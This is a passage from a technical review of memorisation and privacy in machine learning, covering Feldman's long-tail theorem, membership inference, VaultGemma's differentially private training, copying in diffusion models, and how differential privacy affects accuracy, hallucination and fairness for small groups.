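The argument depends on many subpopulations having a frequency near 1/n. If every subpopulation has a frequency either well above 1/n or below 1/(2n²), a learner can ignore all the examples seen once and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. More data can also reduce the accuracy lost by limiting memorisation. In one of Feldman's calculations, with 5,000 subpopulations, capping memorisation at 0.5 lowers accuracy by 3.5 points with 10,000 records but only 1.5 points with 50,000.

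### A test on image classifiers

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) looked for this effect in real classifiers. They trained 2,000 classifiers on random 70% samples of ImageNet and 4,000 on samples of CIFAR-100, then compared the classifiers that had trained on a given image with those that had not. This avoided retraining without each image in turn, which would have taken millions of runs.

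About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation score of 0.3 or more. Removing them from the training set lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6. The memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to accuracy than randomly chosen ones.

More specifically, the theory predicts that individual training images should help with individual test images. On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image made the classifier at least 15 percentage points more likely to get a particular test image right. The pairs involved 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of those were paired with just one training image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all the loss fell on the 888 test images, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%.

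This is good evidence that some memorisation improves accuracy, but two details weaken it. First, pairs with an effect above 40 points were almost always near-duplicates or photographs taken on the same occasion. Such pairs result from how people assembled the datasets, though they make up less than a fifth of the total. Second, about 18,100 of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25, but at most 6% of them belonged to the 1,015 pairs. Some of the others would probably have helped with images outside the small test set. Even so, the classifiers seem to have memorised many labels for little benefit, as the theory predicts when a learner can't tell useful examples from useless ones.

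### The records that stay exposed

Memorised outliers are also the easiest records to attack. In *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting*, the best CIFAR-10 classifier, trained with weight decay and dropout, was right on 91.8% of unseen images, but a membership inference attack still had an AUC of 0.56. Most of the training images that the attack could identify at a false-positive rate of 1% were far from the typical members of their class. They included a cat behind a red net and a horse with a rider. The classifier had often relied on irrelevant details, such as the net.

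The study tested a defence aimed at these images. It changes the trained classifier's output by blending an image's scores with those of a typical member of the predicted class, and it blends more heavily the less typical the image is. The attacker's advantage fell from 15.4 to 7.7 points and the AUC from 0.56 to 0.54, while test accuracy did not change.

The defence is not a counterexample to Feldman's theorem, because the classifier still memorises the labels. Its accuracy was 99.85% on training images and 91.78% on unseen ones. The simple attack of Yeom and colleagues, which labels an image a "member" whenever the classifier predicts its label correctly, would therefore still have an advantage of 8.1 points, slightly more than the attacks in the study achieved. The defence hides the classifier's unusual confidence but does not remove the leak guaranteed by the gap in accuracy. The researchers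 left attack success at low false-positive rates to future work, so the most exposed images may not be much safer.

### When a model must store irrelevant details

A memorised label reveals little about a record. Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) proved in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* that for some tasks a near-optimal model must contain most of the information in many of its training examples, including details irrelevant to the task.

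In one task, each record has d yes-or-no features. Each subpopulation fixes a few of them, and the rest are coin flips. The model has to identify which subpopulation a new record belongs to. Only the fixed features help with this, but one example isn't enough to show which features those are. A model with a single example from a subpopulation therefore has to store information about nearly all of its features.

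Another task is a simplified version of language modelling. Each subpopulation has its own random string of d bits, and a training example shows the beginning of the string up to a random point. The model then has to predict the next bit after a new beginning of any length. Since a test might ask for any bit, the model needs them all. For a subpopulation seen once, without noise, it must retain at least

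(d + 1)/2 × (1 − h(2e)) bits

where e is the shortfall from the best achievable accuracy, and h measures the uncertainty of a coin flip in bits. If d = 1,000, a perfect learner must retain about 500 bits, which is the average length of the example. A learner that is one percentage point less accurate must still retain about 430.

If n records are drawn at random from n equally common subpopulations, about 37% of the records will be the only one from their subpopulation. The amount the model must store therefore grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. Brown and colleagues note that unique records from small subpopulations are the most likely to be sensitive, so having to store these records is especially bad for privacy.

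The result also assumes that the subpopulations are unrelated to one another, which is a considerable simplification for language or images, and that their number depends on the number of records. As the data grow, fewer records are unique, and a far smaller model is enough for some of these tasks. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) similarly finds memorisation necessary for data with many yes-or-no features when only one relevant example is available.

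Finally, the theorem is about how much information a model contains, and an attacker might not be able to extract it. But in experiments with classifiers trained on invented data, simple attacks recovered over 97% of the bits in the unique records.

### How far the necessity extends

Liu and colleagues proved that if a model retains little information about which records were in its training set, an attacker can barely distinguish those records from fresh ones. If there are n training records and n fresh ones, and the retained information grows more slowly than n, then for large n an attacker who flags 30% of the training records must also flag nearly 30% of the fresh ones.

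The learners in Feldman's theorem do not meet the condition, because they memorise the labels of a fixed share of their records. The condition also limits only the total leak, so a model that completely exposed √n people (for example, 100 out of 10,000) would satisfy it.

High accuracy on new cases doesn't always require a close fit to the training data, either. In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Ranade and Sahai (2026) studied a simple linear model in which the best predictor fits its training data very badly. Their formulas cover a single training example with the label 1. Suppose this example has a signal of strength 10 in one direction and noise spread over 1,000 others. A model that always predicts zero has a squared error of 1 on both training and test data.

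| Predictor | Prediction for the training example | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact fit | 1 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Lowest test error | 10 | 81 | 0.09 |

The signal is a small part of the example, so giving the signal the right weight also magnifies the noise. The noise mostly cancels out on a new case, but on the training example it matches the noise built into the predictor and adds up.

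This doesn't directly concern the long tail, and a bad fit doesn't make the model private. The model would predict about 0.9, plus or minus 0.3, for a new case with the label 1, so a prediction of 10 would immediately reveal the training example.

### From prediction to generation

These theorems apply most directly to language models, which are trained to predict the next token. Brown and colleagues designed their string task with such models in mind, and their results suggest that a model may have to store some of the text of rare kinds to achieve a low loss on them.

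The case is less clear for a model that people judge by its samples. An image generator can leave out a rare subpopulation and still produce realistic pictures, but they will be less varied. In the example with 10,000 records, a generator that ignored the 1,000 subpopulations that appear once would miss a tenth of the population. To include them, it would have to produce variations on the one record it has of each. Whether these amounted to copies would depend on how much the rare subpopulations share with common ones. A model trained on many pictures of birds in flight might be able to draw a rare species in flight from one photograph of it on a branch.

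In *Does Generation Require Memorization?*, Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) argue that diffusion models need to memorise only at low noise levels. They adapted Feldman's theorem to a diffusion model's error at one noise level. τ₁ again determines how much failing to fit examples seen once adds to the error, but it now depends on the noise level, because adding noise makes subpopulations overlap. Suppose two groups of images differ in one feature, and their averages are three standard deviations apart. An observer could assign a clean image to the right group 93% of the time. When noise makes up 99% of the variance, that falls to 56%. At high noise, rare subpopulations in effect merge into larger ones, so memorising a unique example reduces the error less.

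Ordinary training memorises at high noise anyway when the dataset is small. Shah and colleagues therefore changed the procedure:

1. Choose a cut-off noise level.
2. Make one noisy copy of each training image at that level, and keep it fixed.
3. Above the cut-off, train only on these copies with further noise added, using a loss that corrects for the missing originals.
4. Below the cut-off, train on the clean images as usual.

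High noise levels determine the overall structure of an image, and low noise levels determine its fine detail. The model can therefore take sharp detail from its training images without reproducing their composition.

The fixed copy matters because ordinary training adds fresh noise to the original each time. At the cut-off, samples from an ordinary model that had perfectly memorised one image would be like independent noisy copies of it, and averaging them would recover the original. Under the new method, they would all repeat the same noisy copy. For a pixel whose signal and noise have equal variance, one copy carries half a bit of information about the original, however often it is repeated, while 100 independent copies carry 3.3 bits. (Shah and colleagues' formula gives 50 bits for the independent copies, because it ignores the overlap between them.)

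The next table compares the two training methods. A near-copy is a generated image that is extremely similar to a training image, as measured by a pretrained network with a separate threshold for each dataset.

| Data | Training images | FID, ordinary | FID, noised images | Near-copies, ordinary | Near-copies, noised images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 300 | 16.2 | 15.1 | 48% | 30% |
| Faces | 1,000 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 34% | 7.5% |
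| Faces | 3,000 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 300 | 25.1 | 23.9 | 57% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 10.5 | 10.4 | 43% | 26% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1,000 | 50.2 | 47.2 | 26% | 5.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3,000 | 40.7 | 39.9 | 6.1% | 4.0% |

On the smaller datasets, the method greatly reduced copying and slightly improved the images. Both benefits shrank as the dataset grew. Training on noisy images alone reduced near-copies of the 1,000 faces a little further, to 6.5%, but more than doubled the FID, to 25.6. The clean images at low noise therefore keep the quality high.

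The cut-off needs tuning. If it is too low, training is almost the same as usual, and if it is too high, ordinary training covers so much of the noise range that the model copies again. On 300 faces, the best trade-offs came from values of σ between 0.4 and 4, within the medium range where Dodson and colleagues found most memorisation happens.

The method only slightly reduced how closely images from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, resembled its training images. After fine-tuning on 10,000 captioned images, the model produced images with an average similarity of 0.378 to their nearest training image, and the method reduced this to 0.373. Certain prompts lead such a model to the same training image whatever noise it starts from. Adding the method to an existing defence against this problem reduced the similarity from 0.208 to 0.192 and slightly improved image quality.

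These experiments only partly answer Feldman's argument. Memorisation remains necessary at low noise under Shah and colleagues' own theory, and fine detail can also identify a person. Shah and colleagues offer no privacy guarantee, and they measured copying but not membership inference. The FID is also a poor test of the long tail. It compares the average and spread of image features over a whole collection, so a model could lose many rare subpopulations with little effect on its score.

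## VaultGemma and the cost of guaranteed privacy

Feldman's theorem implies that differential privacy (DP) will reduce accuracy on long-tailed data. VaultGemma, which Google released in September 2025, gives some idea of how large that loss is in a full-scale language model. It has 1 billion parameters, and Google used DP throughout its pre-training. Most developers who use DP apply it only when they fine-tune an existing model. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), argues that this can create a false sense of security, because private fine-tuning does not erase what the model memorised earlier.

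### What the guarantee covers

Google trained VaultGemma on the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles as an earlier model, Gemma 2. It divided the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and the privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ applies to each sequence. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, no attacker can identify more than about 0.74% of the training sequences. If a nine-digit identity number appears in only one sequence, a single guess at it has at most about a seven-in-a-billion chance of being right.

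According to the *VaultGemma* announcement (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the guarantee means that the model essentially does not learn a fact that appears in only one training sequence, though it can generally provide a fact that appears in many.

VaultGemma's guarantee applies to each sequence rather than to each document or person. A long document fills several sequences, and several short ones can share one. Google also sampled some documents more than once, up to seven times, although fewer than three times for most sources. Each copy counts as a separate record under the guarantee. For a document that appears in seven sequences, ε is effectively 14, and e¹⁴ is about 1.2 million. This places no practical limit on membership inference, and the highest possible success rate for one guess at the identity number rises to about 0.12%. Someone whose details appear in 50 sequences has no useful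 guarantee. Sinha and McKenna say that a guarantee for each user would be better where developers can tell which data belong to whom, but web text rarely allows this.

### Why the batches are so large

DP-SGD adds the same amount of noise to the sum of the clipped gradients whatever the batch size, so a larger batch reduces the noise in the average gradient. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures this effect with the noise-batch ratio, which is σ/B for batch size B and a clipping limit of 1.

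VaultGemma used σ = 0.614 and an average batch of 517,989 sequences. The noise affects each of the billion parameters separately, so its total length is about 31,600 (√1,000,000,000) times the noise-batch ratio. The next table compares Google's batch with a more ordinary one.

| Batch size | Noise-batch ratio | Total length of the noise | Greatest possible length of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
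| 1,024 | 0.0006 | 19 | 1 |
| 517,989 | 0.0000012 | 0.04 | 1 |

With 1,024 sequences, the noise vector would be at least 19 times as long as the gradient. Each sequence would take part in fewer steps, so the smaller batch would need somewhat less noise for the same ε, but not hundreds of times less. DP works better with small models because the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters, while clipping holds the gradient to the same limit whatever the model's size.

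The noise can hide a sequence's contribution even though, in any one step, the sequence can add up to 1 to the sum and the noise is only 0.614. Google chose each batch at random, and an attacker does not know which steps used the sequence. Over 100,000 steps, a typical sequence was used about four times and contributed at most 4 in total, while the noise in any one direction accumulated to about 0.614 × √100,000, or 194.

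This made training take far more computation. Google used 2,048 chips to process about 53 trillion tokens, or 53,000 per parameter, whereas the usual recommendation without privacy is 20. Sinha and McKenna add that DP noise makes training less stable, with the loss more likely to spike or diverge. This is what developers usually mean by instability, but DP still guarantees stability in the learning-theory sense.

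To plan such a run, McKenna and colleagues trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, with up to 778 million parameters at 18 levels of noise. They found that the best model for a given amount of computation was usually at least ten times smaller with DP than without. Beyond some point, extra computation helped only if the developer had more data or accepted a larger ε. With 100 million people's data and ε = 1, this point came at a model size of about 114 million parameters. Even at ε = 1,000, which gives no meaningful protection against membership inference, the best design was closer to the one for ε = 1 than to the one for ordinary training.

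They estimated that training a billion-parameter model at ε ≈ 10 would require data from a billion people. This may help explain why VaultGemma still appears to be the largest openly released language model pre-trained wholly with DP. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes the software behind VaultGemma, mentions private fine-tuning of models with several billion parameters, but its only example of private pre-training is VaultGemma. In a Google talk in June, *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice*, Sinha (2026) also concentrated on fine-tuning.

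### Searching for copied text

Google tested VaultGemma for copying on about a million samples of its training data. It gave the model 50 tokens from each sample and compared the next 50 the model produced with the original text. An identical continuation counted as exact memorisation, and one that differed by no more than 10% counted as approximate memorisation. Google found neither kind in VaultGemma, but found some memorisation in every Gemma model trained without DP. Newer Gemma models had memorised less than older ones, but VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training method, so later improvements in training do not explain its result.

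A random sample contains mostly text that appears once or a few times, for which the privacy guarantee is strongest. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* (2026), Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested repeated text, for which the guarantee is weakest. They used 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, an open collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B and 10.7% for Llama 3.2 1B. With five attempts at each passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

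These figures are uncertain because Google has not published the training data and a model can sometimes complete text it has never seen. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found that 24% of apparent 10-token extractions of Wikipedia text from the OLMo 2 model were false positives. Coincidence is much less likely over 50 tokens. In one case, VaultGemma was given the first half of a SHA-1 hash, a random-looking string of 40 characters, and produced the second half. General language skill does not help a model predict a hash. If the hash had been in only one training sequence, the privacy guarantee would have made this outcome about a one-in-nine-billion event, so it was almost certainly in several.

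DP therefore seems to have reduced the copying of repeated text but not eliminated it. The size of the reduction is uncertain because Gemma 2 2B has twice as many parameters as VaultGemma, and larger models usually memorise more, while Llama was trained on different data.

### The price in accuracy

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private model of similar size, and with the largest GPT-2 model, which OpenAI released in 2019. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on four standard tests.

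| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

HellaSwag offers four choices, so guessing scores 25%. VaultGemma scored 14 points above guessing, while Gemma 3 scored 36 points above it. Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. That comparison overstates VaultGemma's performance on HellaSwag, where GPT-2 scored almost nine points higher.

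Privacy accounts for only part of the difference from Gemma 3, which also had a newer design and training method and different data. To isolate the effect of DP, Google would have had to train VaultGemma's network on the same data without clipping or noise, and the technical report includes no such model.

The experiments by McKenna and colleagues come closer, because they changed the noise and kept the network and data the same. More noise generally meant a higher loss. The models made less than one full pass over the data, so each batch was new and the training loss also estimated the test loss. The generalisation gap was therefore close to zero with or without noise, while the test loss rose. This is underfitting, because the noise stops the model from learning patterns it would otherwise have learned. When a model has so much data that it barely overfits, DP has little overfitting to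 remove, and the noise mostly makes the model worse.

### More false statements

Language models that have learned less tend to fill the gaps with invented facts instead of writing less. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) measured this by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. These included 124 articles on AI and 231 on science that did not exist when GPT-J was first trained. The fine-tuned model then wrote each article from its title. An automatic method called FactScore split each result into separate claims and calculated the percentage that the real article supported.

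| Fine-tuning | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| DP, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| DP, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

On the AI articles, ordinary fine-tuning (without DP) raised the score by 4.8 points, but fine-tuning at ε = 16 raised it by only 0.9. At ε = 8, the score was slightly below the original model's, which could be due to chance. The difference between ε = 16 and ordinary fine-tuning was also not statistically significant on these articles, although the other differences from ordinary fine-tuning were.

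Human judges found a larger effect in a sample of 30 AI articles. Among those with higher FactScores, they judged that the source supported 54% of claims without DP and 32% at ε = 16. The judges' ratings often agreed only weakly with the automatic method's, but both showed more false claims with DP. Perplexity would not have revealed the problem, because on many science topics the private model had lower perplexity but was less accurate than the ordinary model.

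Ramesh and colleagues also tested VaultGemma. Gemma 2 2B is a useful comparison because it was trained on the same data, although it has twice as many parameters.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles | Random Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma 1B | 43.2 | 39.5 | 22.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.4 | 50.3 | 28.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 51.9 | 50.4 | 26.6 |
| GPT-2 1.5B | 27.7 | 39.1 | 17.6 |

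VaultGemma scored 5 to 11 points lower than both other Gemma models. Its size might explain the gap with Gemma 2 and its training method the gap with Gemma 3, but differential privacy is a simpler explanation for both. On science, VaultGemma did no better than GPT-2, which predates the articles.

The likely mechanism is that noise flattens the model's predictions. After private fine-tuning, GPT-J spread its probability over more possible next tokens, which made wrong names and dates more likely. Raising the randomness of an ordinary model's output has a similar effect but keeps the tokens in the same order of probability, whereas DP changed that order on the new articles. On articles from GPT-J's original training, the order stayed the same and accuracy hardly changed, so private fine-tuning seems to block new knowledge without damaging existing knowledge.

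In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues trained GPT-2 on invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, for 15 passes. Without noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 appearances per pass, and at ε = 13 or below it learned nothing even with 60 per pass (900 in total). These thresholds do not apply directly to VaultGemma, which learned many facts at ε = 2. The 30 invented facts made up only 580 sentences per pass, far too few for the large batches Google used to dilute the noise.

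### The least that privacy can cost

These results depend on particular training methods, and a better method might reduce the cost. Theorists can instead ask how well the best possible private method would do. Gao, Hung and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private Score Estimation with Applications to Score-Based Generative Models*, answered this in November 2026 for the score, the function that guides a diffusion model from noise to data. They assumed that the data have no heavy tails and that the score changes smoothly. In the smoothest case they cover, the smallest achievable error is approximately

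error ≈ max( n^(−2/(d+4)), (nε)^(−2/(d+2)) )

apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of records and d is how many numbers each record contains. The first term is the error without privacy, and the second is what privacy requires. Gao and colleagues proved both that their method achieves this rate and that no private method can do substantially better.

For n records of d numbers each, the privacy term matters only when ε is below about n^(−2/(d+4)). With a million records, this threshold is 0.01 for two numbers per record and about 0.14 for ten. In the two-number case, the formula gives an error at ε = 0.001 about three times as high as without privacy, but at ε = 1 privacy does not change the rate.

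Their diffusion model also avoids the privacy loss that DP-SGD adds with every training step. It makes only two private estimates from the data, one of the score and one of how the records are distributed. It calculates every denoising step from these estimates, so extra steps don't add to the privacy loss.

This result is encouraging for small tables of data but much less so for images. For a 64 × 64 colour image (d = 12,288), the formula implies that a million images would reduce the error by only about 0.2%, with or without privacy. Real image models do far better because images have structure that these assumptions leave out. The method also divides the data space into a grid, and the number of cells multiplies with every added dimension. The theory weights errors by how common each kind of record is, so a model could do badly on rare groups with little effect on the total error.

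In the formula, the error is the larger of the two terms, so requiring privacy can never lower it. The same is true of the best achievable error in general, because a developer who does not need privacy can still use any private algorithm. Adding DP noise can therefore improve test performance only if the original training method was not the best available.

### When noise improved test accuracy

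In the thesis *Preventing Overfitting in Deep Learning Using Differential Privacy*, Khatri (2017) tested DP-SGD on classifiers, not generative models, in conditions that should favour it. Each artificial record had 200 yes-or-no features. Half of them were pure noise, and the other half each gave a weak clue to the record's class. A small network with no other regulariser fitted its training records perfectly but got about 37% of new ones wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. The table averages ten training runs at each noise level.

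| Training | Training error | Test error | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0% | 37% | 37 points |
| DP-SGD, σ = 2 | 31% | 41% | 11 points |
| DP-SGD, σ = 4 | 32% | 42% | 10 points |
| DP-SGD, σ = 8 | 33% | 43% | 10 points |
| DP-SGD, σ = 40 | 45% | 48% | 3 points |

DP-SGD reduced the gap by about 70% or more at every noise level, but test error was higher with DP-SGD in all 40 comparisons. At σ = 40, the gap nearly disappeared because the classifier had learned almost nothing. Khatri nonetheless considers the reduction a success and describes the test errors as similar.

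In a second experiment, Khatri tracked accuracy over many passes through 1,000 training records and saw "signs" that DP-SGD with a noise level of σ = 4 was slightly more accurate on new records than ordinary training. But with only 1,000 test records, chance can easily move an accuracy of 60% by one or two points, and the same noise level raised the test error in every run of the first experiment.

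The evidence that noise delays overfitting was clearer. Ordinary training reached its final accuracy on both training and new records after about 40 passes. DP-SGD with σ = 8.5 needed about 70 passes to reach its final accuracy on new records but 730 on the training records, which gives a developer much more time to stop training. The thesis did not compare DP-SGD with dropout, weight decay or early stopping, which might have achieved the same without clipping every gradient.

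## Fairness: privacy defences and under-represented groups

Differential privacy (DP) reduces a model's accuracy more for some groups of people than for others. Whether a privacy defence makes a model fairer depends on what fairness means. It can mean equal quality, where the model writes, draws or predicts as well for a small group as for a large one. It can also mean equal exposure, where an attacker finds it no easier to identify the small group's records in the training data than the large group's. A model can meet one of these standards without meeting the other. For example, a generator that ignored every patient with a rare disease would leak nothing about those patients but would be useless to them.

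### Regularisers that hide the author

Mireshghallah, Inan and colleagues (2021) provide the most direct support for the claim that regularising against memorisation is fairer, in *Privacy Regularization*. They trained LSTM language models on company emails and Reddit posts, and tried to keep the models from linking a text to its author. An LSTM condenses the text it has read into a list of numbers, its hidden state h, and uses it to predict the next word.

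In the adversarial version, a second network (the discriminator) tries to guess the author from h. The language model minimises its usual prediction loss plus λ times a privacy loss,

privacy loss = −(1/M) × Σ log P(c | h)

where M is the number of authors, the sum runs over all of them, and P(c | h) is the probability that the discriminator gives to author c. The privacy loss is smallest when every author looks equally likely. With two authors, it is 0.69 if the discriminator gives each a probability of 0.5, and 2.31 if it gives them 0.99 and 0.01. Mireshghallah and colleagues could have simply rewarded the language model for wrong guesses, but a discriminator that always rules out the true author still reveals who it is.

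The discriminator needs one output per author, so it grows with the dataset. The distance-based version does without it:

privacy loss = ‖h − h_other‖² − ‖h − h_same‖²

Here h_other comes from a text by a different author and h_same from another text by the same author. Training pulls different authors' texts together and pushes each author's own texts apart. (The published formula for whole batches has the signs reversed, but the accompanying text describes this version.)

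To compare these regularisers with DP, the researchers chose models with similar perplexity on unseen text. The table shows the more accurate of their two sets of email models.

| Defence | Training perplexity | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 51.3 |
| DP | 63.8 | 69.8 |
| Adversarial | 56.7 | 69.1 |
| Distance-based | 54.8 | 69.1 |

Each defence narrowed the gap between training and test perplexity but made the model worse on unseen text. The researchers picked the models to match, so these figures don't show the best each defence could do.

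Leakage was measured with canaries of five random words. The regularisers did about as well as DP on canaries that an author repeated up to nine times, and better on more frequent ones. The adversarial version slowed training by only 6%, while DP made it 16 times slower. But the DP models had an ε so large that the privacy guarantee was meaningless, and lowering ε to about 7 raised test perplexity to 650.

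The researchers compared the five employees with the most emails and the five with the fewest. The increase in perplexity differed between the two groups by 29 points with DP and 7 points with the regularisers. This is encouraging, but it rests on ten people. The figures also measure change from the undefended model, so they show that the regularisers affected the groups less unequally than DP did, not that they removed any existing inequality. The canary results are averages over all authors, so they don't show whether authors were equally exposed.

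### Why clipping and noise hurt small groups

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) worked out why DP-SGD affects groups differently. Most of their experiments used classifiers. In the clearest one, they cut the number of handwritten 8s in a training set from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each of the other digits.

| Training | Accuracy on 8s | Accuracy on 2s |
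|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97% | 99% |
| Clipping only | 93% | not given |
| Noise only | 93% | not given |
| DP-SGD, ε = 6.2 | 77% | 98% |

In ordinary training, the model keeps getting a rare digit wrong, so its examples produce large gradients that partly make up for their small number. At the start of training, the average gradient had a length of 12 for the digit 8 and less than 3 for the common digits. A batch of 256 images contained about 2.3 eights and 28 of each common digit. The combined gradient of the 8s was therefore about 28, at least a third of that for any common digit, which was at most 84.

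Clipping every gradient to a length of 1 removes this compensation. The 8s can then contribute at most 2.3 to the sum, a twelfth of the 28 that a common digit can contribute. DP-SGD also added noise of 0.8 in every direction, which is about 35% of the 8s' maximum contribution but only about 3% of a common digit's.

Clipping or noise alone did limited damage. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov suggest that without clipping, the gradients of the 8s were large enough to overcome the noise, and that without noise, small clipped gradients could still adjust the parts of the network that no other digit used. With both, the 8s' gradients still had a norm of about 110 after 60 passes through the data, so the model was far from fitting them, and further training didn't help. Larger batches narrowed the difference between the digits, but only by weakening the privacy guarantee.

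The same happened with gender classification of darker-skinned faces, when they made up 500 of 30,000 training images, and with tweets in African-American English. Group size was not the only factor, though, because the private classifier still recognised reptiles well in a set of nature photographs where they were fairly rare.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested a language model trained on posts by 80,000 Reddit users. Overall, it predicted about 18% of next words correctly with or without DP, but with DP it used a narrower range of words. DP also made its predictions less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and much more accurate for users with very small vocabularies, many of whom wrote mostly in emojis that the researchers had replaced with a single symbol.

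### Synthetic records and faces

A private model can also change the size of each group in the data it generates. In *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects*, Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro (2021) tested three DP generators, mainly on tables of census, hospital and shopping records. They found that whether a group grows or shrinks depends on the method.

PrivBayes adds noise to counts of people with each combination of characteristics. It made small groups larger relative to big ones, probably because it replaces negative counts with zero. Suppose a group has 2 members and the noise averages 10 in size. Noisy counts below zero become zero but high ones stay, so the group's average count rises to about 6. The average count for a group of 200 stays at about 200.

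PATE-GAN, which trains many discriminators on separate parts of the data and adds noise to their votes, had the opposite effect, shrinking small groups further as ε fell. When the researchers cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits to a tenth, PATE-GAN produced no 8s even without noise, so its design must be partly responsible. At ε of 0.1 or below, its records also linked a person's sex to income or length of stay, although the researchers had balanced the original census and hospital records to remove any such link. The third generator, a GAN trained with DP-SGD, preserved the proportions in some cases but not others.

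Classifiers trained on the synthetic records generally lost more accuracy on small groups, or gave more erratic results for them, whether those groups had grown or shrunk. Large groups usually lost accuracy too, and Ganev and colleagues sum up the result as "everybody gets poorer". PATE-GAN was a partial exception, since on digits, classifiers trained on its output did slightly better at ε = 5 and ε = 15 than without DP. Heuristic defences can also distort the mix of outputs. With a strong penalty, privGAN generated some digits too often.

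Results for images of faces are less consistent. In *Not All Minorities Are Equal*, Archbold, Hassan and Cheung (2026) privately fine-tuned diffusion models on two collections of photographs. They trained classifiers on the generated faces, tested them on real ones, and checked whether recognition worsened more for rarer groups and features. A higher AUC means the classifiers recognise groups and features better, and a negative correlation means that recognition worsened more for rarer ones.

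| Photographs | ε | Average AUC | Correlation between frequency and loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (40 facial features) | no DP | 0.89 | – |
| CelebA | 10 | 0.79 | −0.08 |
| CelebA | 1 | 0.55 | −0.11 |
| FairFace (race, gender and age) | no DP | 0.87 | – |
| FairFace | 10 | 0.60 | −0.73 |
| FairFace | 1 | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Only one of the four correlations, for demographic groups at ε = 10, is clearly different from zero. The near-zero correlation for the same groups at ε = 1 does not show that the groups were treated fairly, because the classifiers were barely better than guessing for any group. On CelebA, the classifiers also did much worse on common features such as smiling. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise easily destroys features that occupy a small part of the face.

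A model can also be unfair in what it writes about a group. Tenorio, Bhaila and Wu (2026), in *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?*, compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 2 2B. When the models scored pairs of sentences, VaultGemma showed less preference for the stereotyped sentence over its opposite. It was not consistently less biased when it completed texts, made predictions about people from tables or answered multiple-choice questions.

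Even the improvement may not be due to privacy itself. VaultGemma has learned less than the other two models, and a model that has learned less has weaker preferences of every kind. A model that gave every word the same probability would have no stereotypes. DP also limits the influence of single records, so there is little reason to expect it to remove a stereotype that thousands of texts repeat. Tenorio and colleagues cite earlier work in which private fine-tuning made stereotyped output more common, because it weakened the influence of texts that contradicted the stereotype.

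### Higher accuracy, more bias

Better training can recover much of the accuracy lost to DP, but it does not necessarily improve fairness. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* combined several methods for making image classifiers generalise better, including well-chosen batch sizes, averaging over altered copies of each image, and sharpness-aware training, which looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

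To measure bias, the researchers made a skewed version of CIFAR-10 in which five classes were 95% colour images and the other five were 95% grey, so that a classifier could use colour as a shortcut. They tested the classifier on colour and grey versions of the same images. A bias of 0 means that the images it assigned to each class were half colour and half grey, and a bias of 0.15 means a 65–35 split on average. The last column of the table comes from the skewed data and the others from ordinary CIFAR-10.

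| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Attack AUC | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DP, basic training | 71.1% | 1.4 points | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| No DP, all techniques | 92.3% | 0.3 points | 0.65 | 0.09 |
| DP (ε = 8), basic training | 49.5% | 3.8 points | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| DP (ε = 8), all techniques | 81.1% | 1.9 points | 0.53 | 0.15 |

Without DP, the techniques raised accuracy by 21 points and nearly closed the generalisation gap, but the classifier leaked more. With DP, accuracy rose by 32 points and leakage fell slightly. Bias increased in both cases. According to the study, this is because the techniques are designed to raise overall accuracy, and a classifier can do that most easily by improving on well-represented images.

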